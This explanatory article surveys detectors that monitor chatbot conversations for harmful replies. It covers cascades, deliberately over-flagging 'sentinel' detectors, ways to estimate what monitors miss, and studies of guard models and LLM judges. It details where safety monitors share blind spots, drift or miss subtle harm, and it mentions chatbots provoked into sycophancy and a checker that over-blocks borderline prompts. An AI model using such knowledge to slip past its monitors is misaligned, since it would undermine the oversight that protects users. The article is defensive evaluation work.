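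Different models can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. That was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from using different models. Chen, Cai and Zhang, in *HeteroGuard*, tested 20 combinations of three judges on the replies of five models. For several of those models, mixed groups had better precision and fewer false positives than repeated votes by one judge.

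An "any" rule should be compared with a single detector at the same false positive rate, because a single detector would also catch more problems if its threshold allowed more false positives. To keep the combined false positive rate at 2%, an operator must limit two independent detectors to about 1% each, which lowers the sensitivity of both. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that in 15 of 21 pairs of detectors for harmful user requests, both detectors missed the same request more often than they would if their misses were independent. Karne also found that no pair under an "any" rule beat the best single detector at the same false positive rate.

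### What a cascade cannot recover

A cascade's sensitivity is the first stage's sensitivity multiplied by the second stage's sensitivity on the problems passed to it. If the first stage catches 80% of problems and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 76%. A perfect second stage would raise this only to 80%, because the other 20% never reach it.

Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2025), in *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations*, tested a two-stage detector on 400 simulated conversations, 215 of which contained attempts to obtain personal information by deception. The first stage, a majority vote of three small classifiers, missed 23 of the 215. The second stage, an LLM judge, read only flagged conversations, so it could remove flags but not catch the missed cases. When the researchers ran LLMs as classifiers on every conversation, individual models recognised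 between 48% and 78% of those 23 cases. Şenol and colleagues suggest using an LLM to check conversations that the first stage does not flag, instead of those it does.

Another kind of cascade sends the second stage the cases the first detector is unsure about, whether or not it flagged them. This can recover a miss if the first detector was unsure, but not if it was confident. Even if the operator also sent on the confident misses, a second stage similar to the first might repeat them. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared LLM judges with two classifier-like models that return only probabilities. The judges repeated 96% of one model's most confident errors and 86.5% of the other's, compared with about half expected if the errors were independent. Most of the material was essays and dialogue that people had rated for quality, not safety. In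 Şenol's experiment, by contrast, the LLMs recognised many of the problems that classifiers based on word frequencies had missed. A second stage helps most when it is right about the cases the first gets wrong, which an operator can check only on labelled examples.

Nobody later examines what the first stage leaves unflagged, so the usual advice is to make that stage very sensitive. *CARF* (2026) gives the same reason for screening scientific papers this way. Researchers can easily discard an irrelevant paper when they read it in full, but they usually don't recover a relevant one they excluded at the start.

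### The sentinel detector

When a detector over-flags on purpose to catch what others miss, most publications call it a first stage with high recall or high sensitivity, and few call it a "sentinel". In the examples below, the "working detectors" are the ones whose flags normally go to reviewers.

The sentinel can be a copy of a working detector with a lower threshold, but it will share the same blind spots. If the working detector scores a confident but false statement about a drug at 0.001, no practical threshold will catch it. A better sentinel is trained differently, reads more of the conversation, or answers a broader question, such as whether a doctor might object to anything in the reply.

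#### As the first stage of a cascade

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade of this kind, built at Microsoft to find eight risky behaviours by a chatbot, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting itself as better than human company. The first stage is a simple classifier for each behaviour. The researchers chose the highest threshold that still caught at least 90% of the labelled examples, to minimise the text passed to the LLM judge in the second stage. The cascade reports a behaviour only if both stages find it, so its sensitivity on those examples cannot exceed about 90%, and this limit may be lower for conversations that differ from them.

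#### As a place to search for misses

Consider a log of 100,000 conversations with 200 problems. The working detectors flag 1,000 conversations, 140 of which are real problems. The sentinel flags the same 1,000 and 14,000 more, which contain another 56 problems:

| Group | Conversations | Real problems | Share | Expected finds in a random 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by working detectors | 1,000 | 140 | 14% | 98 |
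| Flagged only by the sentinel | 14,000 | 56 | 0.4% | 2.8 |
| Flagged by no detector | 85,000 | 4 | 0.005% | 0.03 |

Only 1.3% of the sentinel's flags are real problems, so it would be useless as an alarm, but it can help show reviewers where to look. The working detectors passed 99,000 conversations, including 60 problems. Reviewers who read 700 of these at random can expect to find about 0.4 problems, compared with 2.8 if they read 700 of the sentinel's extra flags instead.

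An LLM judge could screen all 14,000 extra flags first. A judge with 80% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate would pass on about 324 conversations, 45 of them real problems. But the 56 real problems among these flags are likely to be harder than average, because the working detectors have already missed them. If the judge had similar weaknesses and caught only 30% of them, it would pass on 296 conversations, 17 of them real problems. That is still far better than reading at random, but the operator should not expect the judge to perform as well as it did on ordinary test cases.

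Anthropic compared its safety classifiers with a separate score from Claude for the same purpose. Tamkin and colleagues reported that the classifiers had flagged 31% of one group of conversations about unrestricted role-play with sensitive themes. Staff could then look for misses among the remaining 69%, though not all of those conversations should have been flagged.

#### As a warning that other detectors have drifted

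A detector can become less accurate without any visible fault, for example because a chatbot update changes the wording of harmful replies. Monitoring the detector's scores is one way to notice a change. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compares a classifier's most recent scores with a fixed reference set. For every possible score, the monitor calculates the share of each set at or below it, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. If 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are at or below 0.2, the largest difference is at least 30 percentage points. A difference above a preset limit triggers an alarm.

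Using the last 100 scores, the monitor detected about 87% of the changes that Leong introduced, after an average of about 40 messages. Most of these changes replaced harmless user messages with mainly harmful ones, which is more abrupt than most real drift. On mixed traffic like that of a real service, false alarms were more than five times as frequent unless Leong reset the limit using representative messages. An alarm shows only that the scores have changed, not that the classifier has become less accurate.

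An operator can compare the number of flags from the working detectors with the number from a sentinel, a detector that over-flags on purpose. If both numbers rise together, users may be discussing riskier subjects. If the working detectors' flags fall from 1,000 to 600 while the sentinel still flags 15,000, the working detectors may have started to miss more. Reviewers can check by reading some of the text that only the sentinel flagged.

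A small sample may not be enough to detect drift. Suppose the working detectors now find 98 real problems instead of 140. The sentinel's extra flags now number 14,400 and contain 98 problems instead of 56, so the expected number in a sample of 700 rises from 2.8 to 4.8. But even without drift, reviewers would find five or more in about 15% of such samples, so the operator would need a larger sample or several weeks of results. If the change in wording also affects the sentinel, the comparison may not reveal the drift.

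### Estimating misses from samples

The four problems that the sentinel also misses can show up only in an unflagged sample. The general method is to read a random sample from a group and scale up:

estimated misses = size of the group × share of problems in the sample

*TensorBound* (2026), a study of software faults, gives a real example. An initial filter kept 780 bug reports, and people confirmed 264 of them as relevant. Two reviewers then read a random 600 of the excluded reports and found four more relevant ones. That rate suggests the filter missed about 45 relevant reports in total, so its sensitivity was about 264 ÷ (264 + 45), or 85%. Because the estimate depends on only four cases, its 95% interval is wide, at 14 to 111 missed reports, or a sensitivity of 70% to 95%.

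An operator with a sentinel should draw separate random samples of the sentinel's extra flags and the unflagged conversations. If reviewers find 3 problems in a sample of 700 from 14,000 extra flags, the estimate for all 14,000 is 60, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 175. Reading the 700 with the highest scores instead would probably uncover more problems, but scaling up that result would exaggerate the total.

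The unflagged group is harder to measure. It contains only four problems, so a sample of 700 from its 85,000 conversations will almost certainly contain none. When a sample of n contains no problems, the 95% upper limit on the true share is about 3 ÷ n, which here is 0.43%, or about 360 problems. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the four, reviewers would have to read about 45,000 conversations. A modest sample can show that the detectors are missing many problems, but it cannot confirm that they are missing only a few. Combining samples from several months narrows the range, as long as the detectors and the traffic stay much the same.

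An ensemble can also miss many violations even when only a small share of the comments it leaves unflagged break a rule. In the Reddit study, only 1% of the sampled comments below the 80-vote threshold broke a rule. If the ensemble flagged 2% of all comments and 20% of those broke a rule, the unflagged comments would contain more than twice as many violations as the flagged ones.

### Estimating misses from the overlap of two detectors

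A method from wildlife research gives an estimate without an unflagged sample. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in a second catch are marked. Two detectors can serve as the two catches.

Suppose reviewers confirm 140 of detector A's flags and 120 of detector B's, with 100 problems in both sets. B found 100 of A's 140 problems, or 71%. If B also found 71% of all problems, the total is 120 ÷ 0.71, or 168:

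estimated total = (confirmed for A × confirmed for B) ÷ confirmed for both = (140 × 120) ÷ 100 = 168

Together the detectors found 160 different problems, so both missed an estimated 8. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a version by Chapman that works better for small samples. It adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result, which here also gives about 168. The paper also notes that software engineers have long used the method to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect a design.

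The calculation assumes that B is as likely to find a problem that A missed as one that A found. If the detectors tend to miss the same problems, the estimate will be too low. Suppose the log actually contains 200 problems. Then A missed 60, and B found only 20 of those (33%). Both detectors missed the other 40, which is five times the estimate. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) raises the same objection to methods that estimate models' accuracy from their agreement, because most of these methods assume that the models' errors are independent.

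Mistaken confirmations, by contrast, raise the estimate. In wildlife studies that identify animals from genetic samples, a laboratory error can create a "ghost" animal that nobody ever catches again, which adds to one catch but not to the overlap. Likewise, if reviewers wrongly confirmed ten more of the conversations that only A had flagged, the estimate would rise from 168 to 180. The operator should therefore count only carefully confirmed problems, not raw flags. When reviewers' judgments are sound, the estimate is best read as a minimum, because detectors usually miss some of the same problems.

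Adding more detectors doesn't remove this difficulty. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares nine sets of decisions about which papers to include in a literature review. The researchers had verified 316 eligible papers, but had checked only papers that at least one of four original screening procedures selected. Comparing the sets could therefore show how often they disagreed about these 316, but not how many other eligible papers every procedure had missed. Seven of the 316 appeared in only one set, and people, not an LLM, had selected all seven. This is some evidence for including human readers among the detectors, since people may miss different things than models do.

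### Objections to over-flagging

Reviewers may tire of false alarms and stop noticing real problems. Among the sentinel's extra flags, 249 of every 250 conversations are harmless. If reviewers recognised only 60% of the problems they read, they would find an average of 1.7 in a sample of 700 instead of 2.8, and the estimated number of misses in that group would fall from 56 to 34. The operator can limit this effect by giving reviewers a fixed sample instead of all the extra flags, and by mixing in conversations with known problems to measure how many they notice. Hiding which detector flagged a conversation also helps keep reviewers from dismissing the sentinel's flags in advance. The reviewers in *TensorBound* saw neither the filter's decisions nor each other's.

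Review time is a more serious objection. At three minutes per conversation, reviewers find one problem for every 21 minutes they spend on the working detectors' flags, but one for every 12.5 hours they spend on a random sample of the sentinel's extra flags. The earlier cost rule assigned 5 to a review and 500 to a miss, so a conversation was worth reviewing if it had at least a 1% chance of containing a problem. The extra flags average 0.4%, so reading them at random is not worthwhile unless a miss has a cost above 1,250. Encouragement of suicide, at 50,000 in the same example, is far above that. For milder harms, whether the review is worthwhile depends on what the operator learns, since one miss may reveal a fault that would have hidden many later problems. The sentinel itself can take little compute. On ordinary WildChat conversations, the simple first stage that Akpinar and colleagues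 built eliminated about 97% of the calls to the LLM judge.

Over-flagging also exposes more private conversations to strangers. Akpinar and colleagues note that privacy may make routine human review of flagged conversations undesirable or impossible, and recommend testing detectors on artificial and public conversations instead. Such tests avoid the intrusion but cannot show what a detector misses in the operator's own log. Akpinar and colleagues could not estimate sensitivity on outside conversations either, because they had people check only flagged replies. As a compromise, software can read all the sentinel's flags while people read only a small random sample of them, with names and other personal details removed. Reviewers may be able to judge some problems from the chatbot's reply alone, but they will need the user's messages to judge others, such as whether medical advice was dangerous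 for that person.

Finally, an operator who finds few problems among a sentinel's 14,000 extra flags may conclude that few remain, but the sentinel may miss the same problems as the working detectors. The main protection is to read a sample of the unflagged logs. Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, found critical errors in 4 of 100 randomly chosen conversations that an automated check had rated good. When a sample contains no problems, the operator should report an upper limit on how many could remain, such as "fewer than about 360", rather than zero, because 700 readings cannot show that there are none.

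## Experiments with detectors of harmful statements

Researchers can measure a detector's sensitivity directly only if they know which statements are harmful, and one way to be sure is to insert harmful statements themselves. Suffoletto and Preiksaitis (2025), in *SafetyScan*, started with 37 transcripts of a chatbot counselling young adults about hazardous drinking, in which human raters had found nothing concerning. The researchers copied each transcript and inserted one generated statement into the copy, such as an unsupported treatment recommendation, a discriminatory remark or an invented detail of the client's history. Their detector, SafetyScan, then used an LLM to read all 74 transcripts.

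SafetyScan flagged 34 of the 37 altered transcripts, a sensitivity of 92%, and none of the originals. It missed two inappropriate remarks by the counsellor and one unsupported treatment recommendation, none of them a critical safety failure. It caught all the planted statements that concerned risks to the client, such as suicidal thoughts. Without these, its sensitivity to what the chatbot said was slightly below 92%. The 95% interval for the overall sensitivity is wide, from about 78% to 98%, because there were only 37 cases.

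The test produced no false flags, but by the 3 ÷ n rule for samples with no cases, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 8%. In a log where 1 conversation in 1,000 contains a problem, precision would be about 1% at that rate and about 48% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The test results are compatible with both rates. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would have required about 3,000 harmless transcripts without a single false flag.

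Planted statements may also be easier to find, because they can clash with the text around them and the client's next message does not react to them. A chatbot's own mistakes are more likely to fit the conversation.

### Conversations written for the test

Writing whole conversations avoids this mismatch. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector called ASTRA on 100 conversations between a user and an AI therapist. Three licensed clinicians wrote the conversations, with instructions to make about half of the risky behaviour subtle and half overt. ASTRA is an LLM judge that uses GPT-5-Chat with a prompt defining eight categories of behaviour, four for the user and four for the therapist. Two other people, one a licensed clinician, labelled the conversations, and a third settled the 6% of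 ratings on which they disagreed.

ASTRA's accuracy, the share of conversations it judged correctly, was at least 90% in every category. Its sensitivity ranged from 55% to 100%. The counts below follow from the published rates:

| Category | Caught in first 50 conversations | Caught in next 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist is rude or otherwise inappropriate | 11 of 14 (79%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| Therapist mishandles talk of self-harm | 9 of 12 (75%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
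| Therapist mishandles talk of harming others | 7 of 8 (88%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| Therapist flirts | 8 of 8 (100%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| User shows signs of self-harm | 12 of 12 (100%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |

A detector can miss many of the conversations it should flag and still have high accuracy, because most conversations do not contain the problem. In the second batch, ASTRA missed 5 of the 11 conversations with rude remarks but correctly passed the other 39, so its accuracy was 90%, compared with the 78% that a detector that never flagged anything would have scored.

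ASTRA detected every user who showed signs of self-harm, even subtle ones, but missed 6 of the 23 cases in which the therapist responded badly to such signs. The second task is probably harder because it also requires working out what a good response would have been. Szoke and colleagues suggest that the model may be insensitive to cultural nuance in the rude remarks.

The researchers changed the prompt between the two batches, widening the category for mishandled talk of harming others to include poor responses to signs of child abuse or neglect. Sensitivity fell most in a different category, rude remarks. Because they ran the new prompt only on new conversations, the fall could be due to the prompt, to harder examples or to chance. With 14 cases in one batch and 11 in the other, chance alone could easily explain it.

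The people who labelled the conversations used the same prompt as ASTRA, so the test measures how well GPT-5-Chat applies the definitions in that prompt and would not reveal a kind of harm that they leave out. Problems were also far more common than in a real log, with each of the two weakest categories occurring in about a quarter of the conversations. ASTRA made at least one false flag in 7 of the 100 conversations, a rate that would overwhelm reviewers if it held for a million real ones. Szoke and colleagues caution that the results do not show ASTRA is ready for use.

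A single detector's results depend on how researchers produce the test examples. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes a classifier that detects assistance with suicide, developed with the Canadian AI institute Mila. Its precision and sensitivity were both close to perfect on 1,200 synthetic examples that the developers kept out of training, but its sensitivity was about 89% on a smaller, handcrafted set of indirect and coded cases.

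### Why moderation models miss subtle harm

An operator may prefer a ready-made moderation model to building a detector. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* tests three such models on 258 transcripts of counselling by humans. Earlier researchers had rated 104 of the transcripts as low quality, typically because the counsellor gave orders or potentially harmful advice. The team also trained a small model, Mistral-7B, to recognise harmful replies by a counsellor.

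The paper reports sensitivity and balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and the share of harmless items that a model passes. The false positive rates below follow from those two figures:

| Model | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Omni Moderation | 9% | 3% |
| Google's ShieldGemma | 3% | 0% |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | 34% | 33% |
| Mistral-7B, trained for this task | 51% | 35% |

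Llama Guard flagged harmless items almost as often as harmful ones, so a flag was almost no evidence that an item was harmful. Most of its flags came from its rule against specialised advice. The specially trained model caught 50% more harmful items than Llama Guard with a similar false positive rate, but it still missed almost half of the harmful items.

Detectors miss some harmful replies partly because their rules were written for overt abuse. These rules typically cover hate, harassment, violence, sexual content, crime and self-harm, but a reply can do damage without containing any of these. If a user writes that they have felt worthless for weeks and the chatbot answers that other people have real problems, the answer contains no slur, threat or dangerous instruction. A reply can also be harmful because of what it leaves out. If a user hints at suicide and the chatbot responds with tips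 for better sleep, a classifier that looks for harmful content may not flag the tips.

The rules cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the researchers labelled the transcripts according to OpenAI's own categories and OpenAI's model still found only 9% of the harmful items. The labels are also uncertain, because most are one person's judgment. The two researchers labelled 25 transcripts together and agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), then divided up the rest. The paper does not report how many items were harmful, so it is hard to tell how precise the rates are.

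Llama Guard did much better at recognising danger in what users write. In *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026), ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot, and three others labelled 1,134 of the patients' messages. The three judged 3.7% of these messages unsafe because the messages suggested an imminent risk of self-harm or harm to others. At a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe messages, the larger of two versions of Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 6.6% of the safe ones, so about a third of its flags would be correct. The smaller version wrongly flagged 71% of the safe messages when it caught the same share of unsafe ones.

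Obvious danger in a user's message is probably easier to recognise than a subtly harmful reply, but the setup may also have helped Llama Guard. Farinhas and colleagues described their risk categories to it, gave it examples and adjusted its threshold, whereas the counselling test used each model's own categories. Giving models one another's rules did not work in that test, and classifiers such as Omni Moderation kept to their built-in categories.

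LLM judges also have more trouble with subtle cases. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess replies by GPT-4o-mini in English and in five translations. A reliable judge should give a reply the same verdict in every language. One judge gave the same verdict to all the replies in regulated areas such as finance, so its consistency there is little evidence of reliability. After correcting for chance agreement, the researchers found that the other five were less consistent on those replies than on replies about topics such as violence and crime. The judges also differed over the rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by rating most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give it. The test had no human labels, so it cannot show which judge was right.

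### Dedicated guards and general-purpose models

A "guard" is a language model trained as a safety classifier. Hu compared four guards with six general-purpose models on the same items from six public test sets. Each set supplied about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful:

| Model | False positive rate | Miss rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
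| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

All four guards made fewer false flags than the average general-purpose model and were better calibrated. But Llama Guard and ShieldGemma missed far more harmful items. ShieldGemma's rules cover only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, which labels 14 types. WildGuard and Aegis had lower miss rates than the general-purpose average, but each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the test sets.

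The general-purpose models varied widely around their average. Llama-3.1-8B flagged more than 80% of the harmless items. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly flagged about as many items as Aegis but missed half as many harmful ones. An operator should therefore compare specific models instead of assuming that a guard model is better.

Many of Hu's items are user messages or isolated statements, so the averages are a poor guide to how well the models detect harm in chatbot replies. In BeaverTails, one of the six sets, every item is a prompt with a reply. The general-purpose models missed an average of 35% of harmful items on that set, about twice their average across all six. OLMo-2-7B missed 94%, but the BeaverTails average is still roughly twice the overall average without it.

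Small changes to a prompt can also change which type of error a model mostly makes. Hu asked the general-purpose models to choose between option A, "flag", and option B, "do not flag". On a set of moral judgments that was not part of the comparison with guards, OLMo missed 80% of the immoral actions and wrongly flagged 3% of the acceptable ones. When Hu swapped the letters, OLMo missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73%. Rewording the policy usually had less effect, and the model's main type of error stayed the same in 11 of 12 tests. An operator who changes a judge's prompt should therefore measure its error rates again, even if the new prompt means the same thing.

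Hu took the labels from the original test sets, whose creators had used different definitions of harm. Two recent LLMs agreed closely with the labels on a sample of 150 items, but clinicians or an operator's own reviewers might not. The items are in English, and most are short, so they reveal little about harm that builds up over a long conversation.

Newer guards differ just as much in how often they flag harmless text. In *Exstill* (2026), a vendor compares its own guards with four public ones on 72,229 items from 21 test sets. Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless items, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. Llama Guard 4 also scored much lower at detecting harmful items in English, which suggests that its lower rate of false flags came with more missed harmful items.

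### Incidents that became public

For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected failures of deployed chatbots instead of writing examples. From more than 700 reported incidents, they selected 68 with a credible record of the conversation. In one, Meta's BlenderBot called a Dutch politician a terrorist. GPT-4o drafted a corrected version of each conversation by changing only the chatbot's replies, and the researchers reviewed and edited the drafts. Half of the 136 conversations were therefore harmful.

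The team tested ten moderation systems and three general-purpose LLMs acting as judges. These are some of the results:

| Detector | Incidents flagged | Corrected versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 of 68 (10%) | 0 of 68 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 8 of 68 (12%) | 0 of 68 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 of 68 (43%) | 12 of 68 (18%) |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 of 68 (49%) | 1 of 68 (1%) |
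| LLM Guard | 52 of 68 (76%) | 35 of 68 (51%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | 60 of 68 (88%) | 3 of 68 (4%) |
| GPT-4o as judge | 61 of 68 (90%) | 5 of 68 (7%) |

The paper reports different "FPR" figures because it divides the number of false flags by the number of all flags, not by the 68 harmless conversations. For LLM Guard, this gives 40% instead of 51%.

More than a third of the incidents involved false or invented information. A moderation system that looks for abusive language is not designed to catch polite falsehoods, and it cannot check facts without a source. Most of the systems also read only one message or the latest turn. The LLM judges read the whole conversation and received descriptions of the ten types of failure in the collection, such as damage to a company's brand or bad guidance for a vulnerable person. This extra information may explain their better results as much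 as the models themselves do.

Other features of the test may have favoured the LLM judges. GPT-4o had drafted the harmless versions it later judged. Many of the incidents had appeared in the news, so they might have been in the models' training data.

The scoring also favoured some of the moderation systems. If a system could not read a full conversation, the researchers counted an incident as detected when it flagged any message, including the user's, but in the corrected versions they checked only the chatbot's messages. Such a system could therefore get credit for an incident without flagging anything the chatbot had said, and false flags on users' messages did not count towards its false positive rate.

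Real incidents are a useful complement to invented ones, but these were all published, so failures that users did not notice or report are missing. Le Jeune and colleagues warn that 68 incidents are too few for a quantitative benchmark.

### LLM judges compared with human labels

LLM judges sometimes perform worse than they did on the published incidents. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared three small LLM judges with a trained classifier on 596 replies to harmful requests. Three people had labelled each reply, and the majority verdict was the reference label. The published rates imply that about 270 replies, or 45%, were harmful.

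The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies. The judge based on Phi-3.5-mini caught 64.8%, and the judges based on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B caught 17.4% and 5.9%. The judges' precision was between 81% and 94%, so most of their flags were correct. An operator who read only flagged replies might have trusted the two Qwen judges without noticing that each missed more than 80% of the harmful replies.

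Part of the gap may come from the setup. Gao did not tune the judges' prompts, and the judges answered only "yes" or "no". Flagging replies at a lower probability of "yes" might have caught more of the harmful ones. The classifier had an advantage because the creators of HarmBench, the benchmark that supplied the replies, had built it for this purpose. It also wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless replies. Its precision was 83.5% in the test, but would fall below 1% if only 1 in 1,000 replies were harmful.

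Larger judges are not reliably accurate either. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compares three frontier models' ratings of mental health conversations with a psychologist's and concludes that none of the models is reliable enough to grade safety on its own. The reference labels come from only one psychologist, and another might disagree on subtle questions.

Some detector errors can be identified without expert opinion. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) used a rule that a reply to a user in crisis must include a recognised crisis resource, such as the American helpline number 988. Of 65 replies that included one, Llama-3.3-70B, acting as a judge, wrongly marked 55 as missing it. When the researchers asked the same model factual questions about each reply, it correctly identified a resource in 54 of those 55. The model could find the information but did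 not use it correctly in its overall verdict.

Lyu and colleagues therefore had the model answer 15 factual questions, used a text search to look for the emergency numbers, and applied fixed rules to the results. This system cannot flag a resource as missing after recording it as present, and reviewers can trace each verdict to particular facts. However, it treats any uncertain fact as a sign of danger. Measured against labels from two trainee clinical psychologists, it raised false crisis alarms in 48.1% of cases, compared with 28.4% for the LLM judge.

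## Experiments that change sensitivity or combine detectors

Testing a detector at several settings shows how many misses a more sensitive setting avoids and how many false positives it adds. Weber and colleagues (2026) tested one language model with five prompts, each written to be more sensitive than the one before. With each prompt, the model judged the same 200 segments from real conversations with a deployed mental health chatbot. Five clinicians had independently labelled each segment for signs of suicide risk or another crisis.

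The least sensitive prompt caught 13% of the segments that the clinicians' consensus marked as risky. The two most sensitive prompts caught 98.9% and 100%, but the false positive rate also rose. An operator can therefore adjust an LLM judge's sensitivity across almost the whole range by changing the prompt, without training, although each prompt gives only one setting. The model took less than a second per verdict on average, which is fast enough to run during a conversation.

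A sensitivity of 100% means little without the false positive rate, because a prompt that flagged every segment would also achieve it. The sample is also small, since a sensitivity of 98.9% most likely means one miss among about 90 risky segments. By the 3 ÷ n rule, a prompt that missed none of 90 could still miss about 3% of new ones.

Weber and colleagues accept the extra false positives and propose a way to make them less disruptive. A cautious detector, separate from the chatbot, would switch the conversation into an emergency mode, in which the chatbot keeps supporting the user under stricter safety rules. A false positive would then do little damage to the conversation, though it would still take up a reviewer's time if people also read every flag.

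### Errors on cases that clinicians dispute

Weber and colleagues also found that the model's errors closely matched the cases on which clinicians disagreed. They conclude that most errors reflect uncertainty that no detector could remove. This is surely true of some errors. If five clinicians split three to two, one picked at random has a 40% chance of contradicting the majority, and we can hardly expect a model to do much better.

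But the experiment itself is evidence against the general conclusion. The same model read the same segments each time and missed 87% of the risky ones under one prompt and none under another. The segments therefore contained enough information for the model to flag them, and most of the misses under the first prompt came from its threshold for flagging a segment. The overlap between errors and disagreements would appear even if a much better detector were possible, because detectors tend to make most of their errors on borderline cases, and clinicians disagree about those cases too.

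How much clinicians disagree also depends on what they have to decide. In *Beyond Simulations*, clinicians checked sessions with another mental health chatbot for suicidal thoughts or self-harm and agreed on 332 of 343 sessions (97%). Given that they confirmed 80 cases, they would have agreed on about 64% by chance. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Vasan, Djordjevic and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate language models' replies. Despite a shared rubric, their intraclass correlation was only 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. They disagreed most about the most safety-critical items.

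Experts thus seem to agree more easily on whether a user may be in danger than on whether a reply was good. This is a problem for detectors of harmful replies, because their measured sensitivity can depend heavily on whose labels the researchers use.

*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports a small trial that used a deliberately sensitive safety classifier. In the trial, 8% of participants triggered at least one safety alert. A clinician reviewed every alert and found none serious enough to require a phone call. The workload was manageable, but the trial excluded people with suicidal thoughts, so it provides little evidence of how many alerts a broader group would trigger or how many emergencies the classifier would miss.

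### Prompt changes with unintended effects

Rewriting a prompt can also raise the number of flags without improving the detector's judgment. Lyu and colleagues revised the rules of their crisis checker with clinicians and reworded the prompt that extracts facts from each conversation. On 500 borderline prompts from a test for excessive caution, the revised system blocked 80 (16%), up from 30 (6%) before the changes.

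The new rules accounted for a net 6 of the 50 extra blocks, and the reworded prompt for the rest. The increase was concentrated in 56 cases in which the model's answer did not fit the required format. Because the system treats uncertain facts as signs of danger, such answers could lead to a block regardless of what the user had written. This problem would not have been visible from the block rate alone, so an operator who changes a prompt should read some of the newly flagged cases to learn why they were flagged, and count malformed answers separately.

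### A simple classifier followed by an LLM judge

A very sensitive detector is more useful if a second one can remove its false positives. Akpinar and colleagues tested this with the Microsoft cascade, in which a simple classifier selects replies and an LLM judge makes the final decision. They look for behaviours that could lead to harm, because whether an affectionate or flattering reply hurts someone depends on the user and on what happens over many conversations.

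The eight behaviours are:

- claiming to be conscious
- claiming to have a human past
- claiming to have a body
- claiming to have emotions
- urging users to stay because the chatbot needs them
- offering itself as a substitute for human relationships
- promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence
- helping the user to invade someone's privacy

Because such replies are uncommon, the researchers tried to provoke them. For each behaviour, they used software to turn a written definition into 700 single prompts and 300 longer scenarios, and ran these mainly on models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google. This produced 47,062 usable replies. An LLM, usually GPT-5.4.2, then checked each reply three times for all eight behaviours, and the majority answer for each behaviour became the label. Only 2.7% of the 373,873 labels were positive, partly because each prompt aimed at one behaviour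 and the other seven were usually absent.

One person labelled 644 of the replies using the same definitions and agreed with the LLM on 92.4% of the labels. Agreement ranged from 83.1% to 98.9% across the behaviours. The researchers selected these replies to include enough positive cases, so the figures do not come from a random sample.

The classifier works on an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents a reply's content. For each behaviour, it multiplies the numbers by learned weights, adds the results and converts the sum into a score. A small neural network, which can learn more complicated patterns, ranked the replies no better.

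The researchers used 70% of the human-labelled replies for Platt scaling and for choosing thresholds. When the classifier worked alone, they chose the threshold with the best balance between precision and sensitivity. As the first stage of the cascade, it had a looser threshold that caught at least 90% of the cases. They tested the detectors on the remaining 30%, or about 193 replies. These are the averages over the eight behaviours:

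| Detector | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 | Judge calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 76.3% | 74.2% | 0.744 | 100% |
| LLM judge alone | 80.1% | 77.9% | 0.771 | 0% |
| Cascade | 86.0% | 76.1% | 0.791 | 73% |

F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

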